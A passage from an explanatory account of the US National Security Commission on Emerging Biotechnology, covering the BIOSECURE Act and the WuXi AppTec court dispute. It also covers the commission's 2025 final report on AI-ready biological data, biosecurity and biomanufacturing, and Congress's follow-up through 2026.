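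Anna Puglisi of Georgetown University replied that the market was already distorted. She described BGI as a subsidized national champion in a system that blurs the line between civilian and military work. "Competition is one thing," she said. "Unfair competition is another thing." Her argument supports acting against BGI's subsidies, but it doesn't help a small American drug company replace a cheaper supplier.

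### How the bill became law

A Senate committee approved its version of the bill 11 to 1 on 6 March 2024, the day before Kelly testified, and amended it to exempt existing contracts. Congress left the bill out of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 and didn't pass it separately, according to Covington's *BIOSECURE Act Moves Closer to Enactment* (2025). In October 2025, more than a year after Kelly had left the commission, the Senate added a version to the next year's defense bill. President Trump signed the final text on 18 December 2025, as section 851 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026.

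Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act becomes law* (2026) explains that the basic prohibition survived, but Congress changed how the government chooses which companies to bar. The early bills named four companies, including BGI and WuXi AppTec, while the enacted law requires the White House budget office to publish a list of companies of concern within a year and update it at least annually. The office can include companies from the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies if they deal in biotechnology equipment or services, and it can add others through a review with national security agencies.

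Congress also softened the law's effect on existing business. If the government designates a company later, contracts that already involve it are protected for five years, though this grace period doesn't apply to companies already on the Pentagon's list. The law covers federal grants as well as purchases, but not Medicare and Medicaid payments for patients' care, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIOSECURE Act enacted to restrict U.S. transactions with "companies of concern"*. A drug maker can therefore use a listed Chinese supplier for a medicine and still get paid when Medicare patients take it, as long as it keeps that supplier out of its federal contracts and grants.

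The ban will also take a long time to start. According to Fox Rothschild's *New BIOSECURE Act Targets Foreign Linked Biotech*, the budget office has 180 days after the first list to issue guidance, and the government then has a year to revise its purchasing rules. The restrictions begin 60 to 90 days after that. If officials use all the time they have, the first restrictions will start around August 2028.

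### The dispute over WuXi AppTec

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added WuXi AppTec to its list of Chinese military companies. The list also included BGI Group and two other sequencing companies, MGI Tech and Complete Genomics, according to Ropes & Gray's *Department of Defense Releases Updated 1260H List That Includes WuXi AppTec* (2026). WuXi AppTec therefore faced the restrictions that Congress had declined to impose on it by name. Analysts quoted in Zhang's *Chinese pharmaceutical firms' cost advantages trump Pentagon blacklist* (2026) still expected Western drug makers to keep working with Chinese companies because of the savings.

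WuXi AppTec sued three days after the listing. On 7 August, James Boasberg, the chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, granted a preliminary injunction. According to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026), he did so because the department had confused the share of a fund's money invested in WuXi with the share of WuXi that the fund owned. A fund can put a tenth of its money into a large company and still own only a small fraction of that company.

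The Pentagon took WuXi AppTec off the list in November. The company's win isn't final, because the order was preliminary and Boasberg allowed for a new designation if the department explained its evidence accurately (EconoTimes, *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction*, 2026). The budget office could also designate WuXi AppTec through the separate review.

The episode shows that King's objection was partly right. Congress can name a company in a statute without meeting the standards of evidence that courts apply to agencies. Once Congress left the naming to agencies, WuXi AppTec could make the Pentagon defend its reasoning before a judge, and that reasoning failed at this early stage.

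BGI is in a weaker position. On 28 October 2026, the Select Committee on the CCP announced that the Department of Homeland Security had banned imports from three BGI companies over ties to forced labor in Xinjiang (*DHS Bans Imports From Three Chinese Genomic Companies*, 2026). BGI had already denied, in a June statement to the state-run Global Times, that China's government or military controls it (*China's WuXi AppTec sues US Defense Department over being put on blacklist*, 2026).

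The Trump administration has also moved toward restricting investment, as Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi called for in 2024. *New scrutiny for China biotech deals* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the administration proposed screening or prohibiting certain deals with Chinese life sciences companies in October 2026. The budget office's first list under the BIOSECURE Act is due by 18 December 2026.

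## The April 2025 final report and the reactions to it

The commission published its final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), on 8 April 2025, seven months after Kelly left. Todd Young, as chair, and Michelle Rozo, still vice chair, signed the opening letter, and all 11 remaining commissioners backed the report. Kelly had been chair for most of the research, which ran from April 2023 to February 2025.

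The commissioners concluded that China was "quickly ascending to biotechnology dominance" and that the United States had about three years to act before it risked falling behind for good. They wanted to speed up American innovation and slow China down. Their 49 recommendations fall under six "pillars": national coordination, private investment and manufacturing, defense, research, the workforce, and allies. They said Congress "must" carry out the 18 top priorities and "should" carry out the other 31. They asked for at least $15 billion over five years.

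### The race with China

The commission's interim report had described the United States as the world leader. Young and Rozo now wrote that the country was falling behind in key areas. They cited synthetic biology, in which researchers in the United States published 45% of the world's most highly cited papers in 2010 and Chinese researchers published 13%. By 2023, the American share had fallen to 7% and the Chinese share had risen to 60%. Drug companies based in China launched 28% of clinical trials in 2023, up from 3% a decade earlier.

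Citations and trial counts only roughly measure who can make useful products. The commissioners were also inconsistent about who was ahead. Their chapter on coordination says the United States still "enjoys the global lead in biotechnology". The United States could lead overall while losing ground in some fields, but the three-year deadline would then need a separate justification, and the executive summary offers little beyond the speed of China's rise.

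The figures on medicines are also confusing. The executive summary puts China's share of America's most commonly used medicines, such as ibuprofen and acetaminophen, at up to 90%. Later pages put its share at 70% for acetaminophen and up to 28% for all imports of active drug ingredients. These numbers measure different things. CSIS's *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report*, a mostly supportive summary from a Washington think tank, repeats the 90% figure and leaves out the 28%.

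BioCentury, a trade publication for the drug industry, observed that the commission treats biotechnology as zero-sum. The commissioners ask readers to imagine that researchers in Shanghai cure cancer and that China then cuts off the drug during a crisis over Taiwan. This is a good reason to want a second supplier but a poor reason to slow Chinese research, because without that research there would be no drug to withhold.

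ChinaFile's *Closing the U.S. to Chinese Biotech Would Do Far More Harm* (2022) made the opposing case before the final report, arguing that biotechnology depends on international collaboration more than other high-tech industries do, especially collaboration between the United States and China. The commissioners made some concessions to this view, though these do little for joint research. They wanted to work with China "where prudent" on preventing accidents and misuse, and they wanted narrow export controls because important technologies are spread across many countries. They also acknowledged that small companies often have to choose between doing business with China and going out of business, so restrictions had to come with new markets elsewhere.

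The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could also consider competitiveness in a broader context than the Defense Department and China.

### AI and biological data

Kelly had complained in 2024 that biology lacked large, shared datasets for training AI, and the commission had promised in its interim report to work on the problem. In the final report, the commissioners wrote that much of the existing data is hard to combine. Laboratories record results in different ways, sometimes even within one institution, and the main federal genetic collections are spread over several databases. A researcher may spend months cleaning and matching datasets to answer one question. The Protein Data Bank, which made AlphaFold possible, is unusually useful because every submission must meet strict rules on quality and description.

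The commissioners proposed a Web of Biological Data, to be run by a national laboratory under the Department of Energy. One site would give researchers standardized data from many sources, along with tools for analyzing it. The laboratory would spend two years testing the system on existing datasets, then start connecting it to all biological data from federally funded sources. Access rules would depend on how sensitive the data is, so a plant genome would be easier to get than a medical record.

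The National Institute of Standards and Technology would define "AI-ready" data. At a minimum, the data would have to be available in raw form, have machine-readable descriptions, and be accessible to other software within a year of collection. The institute would test the definition for two years to make sure it didn't overburden researchers. Over the next three years, the government would make the standard a condition of funding for large datasets, with case-by-case exemptions.

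This is more specific than anything in the interim report, and it resembles the central data office that the commission's staff had suggested in January 2024. The commissioners accused China of exploiting public data from around the world while closing off its own, yet a single, well-organized entry point to American data would be as convenient for Chinese researchers as for American ones unless the access controls worked. Strict controls would make the system less useful to everyone else.

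Some of the data also hasn't been collected yet, so better organization wouldn't be enough. The commissioners wanted the Interior Department to sequence organisms on public lands, and they noted that American natural history collections hold 800 million to 1 billion specimens, mostly untouched by researchers. Sequencing them would produce a lot of DNA data, but not the experimental labels that Kelly had told ChinaTalk were missing. The recommendation for a network of cloud labs, another idea from the 2024 staff papers, therefore seems to address the bottleneck more directly.

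New biotechnology centers in the national laboratories would take on "grand research challenges", large, coordinated attempts to solve a hard problem. One would try to make engineered biology predictable, and another would do the same for moving a product from the laboratory to a factory. The National Academies, which the commission had hired to study AI and automation in biotechnology, proposed another network under the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to produce AI-ready data, set up test sites and assess risks.

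### Biosecurity

Only one of the 49 recommendations is clearly devoted to biosecurity. It calls on Congress to make federal agencies promote "safe, secure, and responsible" work in biotechnology. This could cover DNA synthesis screening and safeguards on AI tools, but the recommendation mentions neither. In the interim report, the commission had planned to study who should be responsible for screening. The four organizations that responded in 2024 had wanted Congress to require screening of every order and testing of the most capable AI models.

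Counting recommendations is a crude way to judge priorities, since one can contain several measures, and this one is among the 18 that Congress "must" carry out. Still, the section on harms is about six pages long, while the chapter on private industry is about 30.

The commissioners said they had left general biodefense to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. That division is reasonable for natural outbreaks, but it doesn't explain why the report covers DNA screening so briefly, since emerging biotechnology created that problem. They also argued that mastering biotechnology is the best deterrent to biological weapons, because a country with better tools can detect an attack and respond to it. Faster vaccines would help after a release, but they wouldn't stop someone from ordering dangerous DNA.

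The final report gave detection more attention than the interim report, which had one sentence on wastewater monitoring. The commissioners now wanted the Pentagon to deploy a large-scale detection system that is "pathogen-agnostic", meaning that it doesn't have to be set up to look for a particular microbe. Such a system could in principle catch an engineered pathogen that a test for known diseases would miss.

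The Federation of American Scientists had signed the 2024 response, but its support for the final report wasn't conditional on those stricter rules. *Position on National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Final Report* (2025), published two days after the release, endorsed the report and its recommendations. The federation welcomed the prospect of a unified national strategy and of economic benefits for the country.

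Young has since presented the commission's job as partly about rare disasters, telling The Washingtonian: "Our job in government is to deal with tail risks." The commission's September 2026 newsletter quotes the profile in which he said this. That month a House science subcommittee held a hearing titled *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* (2026). The White House issued its policy on DNA synthesis screening in November.

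### Biomanufacturing

Most biomanufacturing is fermentation. A company puts engineered microbes in a tank with sugar or another raw material, which the microbes turn into the product, and then separates the product from the waste. A process that works in a flask may fail in a tank thousands of times larger, so investors want to see it work at an intermediate size first.

Many companies get stuck at that intermediate step. According to the final report, a precommercial plant can cost $100 million to $200 million, and a full commercial one up to $2 billion. Venture capitalists will often pay for the early science, and private equity firms will pay to expand a proven product, but money is scarce in between. American companies often go abroad to use someone else's tanks.

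The commissioners wanted the Energy and Commerce departments to build a network of shared plants and expand the ones the Energy Department already has. Each new Energy Department plant would have at least one 75,000-liter tank. Companies would pay to use the plants, as they do at a nonprofit pilot plant in Ghent, Belgium, which the European Union and local government helped build. If a plant didn't meet companies' needs, it would lose customers, and the drop in fees would alert the government early. The commissioners also told Congress not to add plants without evidence of demand. A separate $120 million center would develop new ways to manufacture medicines.

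For defense, the commission wanted at least $762 million over five years for a Pentagon program that helps companies build commercial plants for products such as rocket propellant, jet fuel and ship coatings. The program had already awarded 34 companies more than $60 million in total for planning. The Pentagon intended to award up to $100 million per company for construction, so $762 million would pay for only seven awards of the maximum size. The request followed from the interim report, in which the commission had asked Congress to protect the same Defense Production Act account. As of December 2024, neither chamber's spending bill had set aside money from that account for the program.

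A factory also needs buyers. The Pentagon would sign two kinds of purchase agreement. In an advance market commitment, the government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, if someone can make it at the agreed price and quality. In an offtake agreement, it promises repeated orders of a product that already exists. Either one gives a company something to show its investors. The Pentagon would also have to revise military specifications that only traditionally made products can meet.

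The commissioners' own example shows that money wasn't the only obstacle. Congress had given BioMADE, a public-private manufacturing institute sponsored by the Pentagon, $400 million in fiscal 2023 and 2024 to build shared plants. As of December 2024, a disagreement over what the law allowed was still delaying the first plant, in Minnesota.

### A White House office and an investment fund

The commissioners' first recommendation was a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President. The president would appoint its director, who would write a national strategy, help simplify regulation and report to Congress every year. The director would also hold a post in the White House budget office and oversee biotechnology spending across the government, which would make the director harder to ignore.

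The interim report had included a smaller version of this idea, a proposed committee of regulators. The new office would cover research, security and the workforce as well. The commissioners also wanted an Office of Global Competition Analysis, which the staff had suggested in 2024, to compare American technology with that of rivals.

The commissioners wanted agencies to exempt familiar products from regulation and hire more people to review new ones. Experts had told them that the Food and Drug Administration had only nine employees working on the food safety of engineered plants and microbes. The Department of Agriculture's reviewers received an average of 4.5 requests a year from 1992 to 2022, and 43 in 2023. Representative Ro Khanna, one of the commissioners, said in a press release posted by giant.fm that "American ingenuity is stifled by outdated regulations".

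The commission finished its research in February 2025, before most of the Trump administration's cuts to research funding and agency staff that year. It described regulators as overstretched and research funding as stagnant, but both problems may have been worse than described by the time Congress read the report.

The other large proposal was an Independence Investment Fund, which would buy stakes in technology start-ups important to national security. The Commerce Department would set priorities, but a private manager would choose the companies. About 30% of the money would go to biotechnology. The commissioners hoped the fund would eventually support itself from its profits, but thought it might need a second, smaller payment from Congress after about ten years. They argued that no existing federal fund was meant to create an American competitor to WuXi AppTec.

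Venture capitalists and other large investors would sit on the fund's advisory board. They would know the market, but some might own shares in companies that the fund could help. The commissioners asked for strict accountability rules to prevent conflicts of interest at a separate foundation, which would support regulators and could receive industry funding. They didn't ask for similar rules in their description of the fund, which is surprising after the dispute over Kelly's and Schmidt's investments.

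The commissioners defended the $15 billion as a way to avoid a much larger bill later. Congress had put more than $50 billion into semiconductors in 2022, after the country had lost most of its ability to make the most advanced chips. It would be harder to tell whether the biotechnology money had worked, because it would be spread over fuels, medicines, crops, data and much else, while chip makers mostly needed a few kinds of very expensive factory. The commissioners also said they didn't want the government "picking winners". A private fund manager would keep politicians away from individual investments, but the Pentagon would still choose which companies got up to $100 million for a factory.

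### Kelly after the commission

On 9 June 2025, two months after the final report came out, Kelly discussed biotechnology and China with Mike Gallagher at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. Gallagher had questioned Kelly at the 2024 hearing and had since left Congress. The institute's event announcement, *Why the US Needs to Win the Biotechnology Race against the CCP* (2025), described Kelly as Ginkgo's chief executive and "one of the leading experts" on the Chinese government's biotechnology programs, but did not mention the commission or its recommendations.

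The Hudson Institute claimed "strong evidence" that China was working on biological weapons that would target people by their genetics. The commissioners had been more careful, citing a State Department assessment that Chinese research with both civilian and military uses may violate the Biological Weapons Convention. The stronger claim is Hudson's and shouldn't be attributed to Kelly. But he was at least willing to appear at an event whose title matched the final report's view of biotechnology as a race that one country wins.

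### What Congress has done

By 1 August 2026, 16 months after the report's release, Congress had enacted 26 provisions reflecting 25 of the 49 recommendations, according to the commission's September newsletter (NSCEB, 2026). Members had also introduced 32 separate bills containing the commission's ideas, and at least one chamber had acted in some way on 40 of the recommendations.

The count is the commission's own, though, and includes recommendations that Congress adopted only "in part". A match between a recommendation and a law also doesn't prove that the commission caused the law. The Congressional Research Service gave a bill on joint research between the Energy and Agriculture departments as an example of legislation that could address part of the recommendation on coordination. The House had passed that bill on 24 March 2025, two weeks before the final report came out.

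The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 was the biggest step. It enacted more than a dozen recommendations, according to Wikipedia's article on the commission. It also contained the BIOSECURE Act, which closely resembles the commissioners' proposal to keep federal contractors away from certain Chinese suppliers. Congress almost always passes the annual defense bill, so a small provision included in it doesn't need its own majority or floor time.

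The coordination office, the commission's first recommendation, has made slower progress. Soon after the final report came out, the commissioners in Congress introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, which would create the office. The recommendation had apparently not been carried out by September 2026, when Young was still making the case for a biotechnology leader in the White House who "has the president's ear", as Maddox (2026) reported in *Why a US senator wants a biotech leader in the White House*.

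Other proposals have reached Congress as separate bills. The commission posted the Independence Investment Fund Act in December 2025. Its 2026 releases include the BIO-SCALE Act and *Biotechnology Key to Securing Critical Mineral Supply Chains* (NSCEB, 2026). The BIO-SCALE Act would have the Commerce Department set up at least three nonprofit plants for testing production at larger scale. The more modest BEDROCK Act, introduced on 27 August 2026, would put a senior Commerce official in charge of making American biomanufacturing competitive and require a study of its supply chains. Three workforce bills would count the government's biotechnology staff, support training, and help high schools teach the subject.

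The next defense bill was a natural place for some of the commission's recommendations. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

### The later papers

After its final report, the commission published three main discussion papers. Its staff wrote them with input from the commissioners, though the contents aren't necessarily official positions, according to NSCEB's *New Analysis Since April 2025*.

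The first, *Future of Science*, came out on 25 November 2025. It warned that the United States was losing its edge in science generally, as well as in biotechnology. It called for changes to how the government funds research and for more use of AI and automation, including "autonomous scientific discovery". The final report had mostly asked for more money and better data, so this was a broader criticism of American science, and restrictions on China couldn't fix the problems it described.

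The second paper, from December 2025, returned to the subject of China. According to the National Law Review, it argued that over 20 years China had built an industry covering every stage from research to production, helped by unfair trade practices. This adds detail to the April argument.

The paper on regulation filled a gap left in April, when the commissioners promised more specific advice for each of the three regulatory agencies. The staff laid out 83 policy options, 30 for the whole government and 53 for particular kinds of product (medical products, plants, microorganisms and animals). Organizing the options by product makes sense because a developer with one engineered plant may have to deal with all three agencies.

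In autumn 2026 the commission turned to narrower subjects. It published papers on brain-computer interfaces and on using microbes to extract copper, followed on 15 October by one on how biotechnology could secure America's fertilizer supply (Bergeson, 2026). The paper on brain-computer interfaces was a slight change of course, because the commissioners had said in April that the technology wasn't a primary focus. The paper also warned that China was emerging as the new leader in that field too.

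The commission's legal authority expires on 31 December 2026. In the September newsletter, its staff asked each supporter to think of one new action they could take in 2027 to continue the work.
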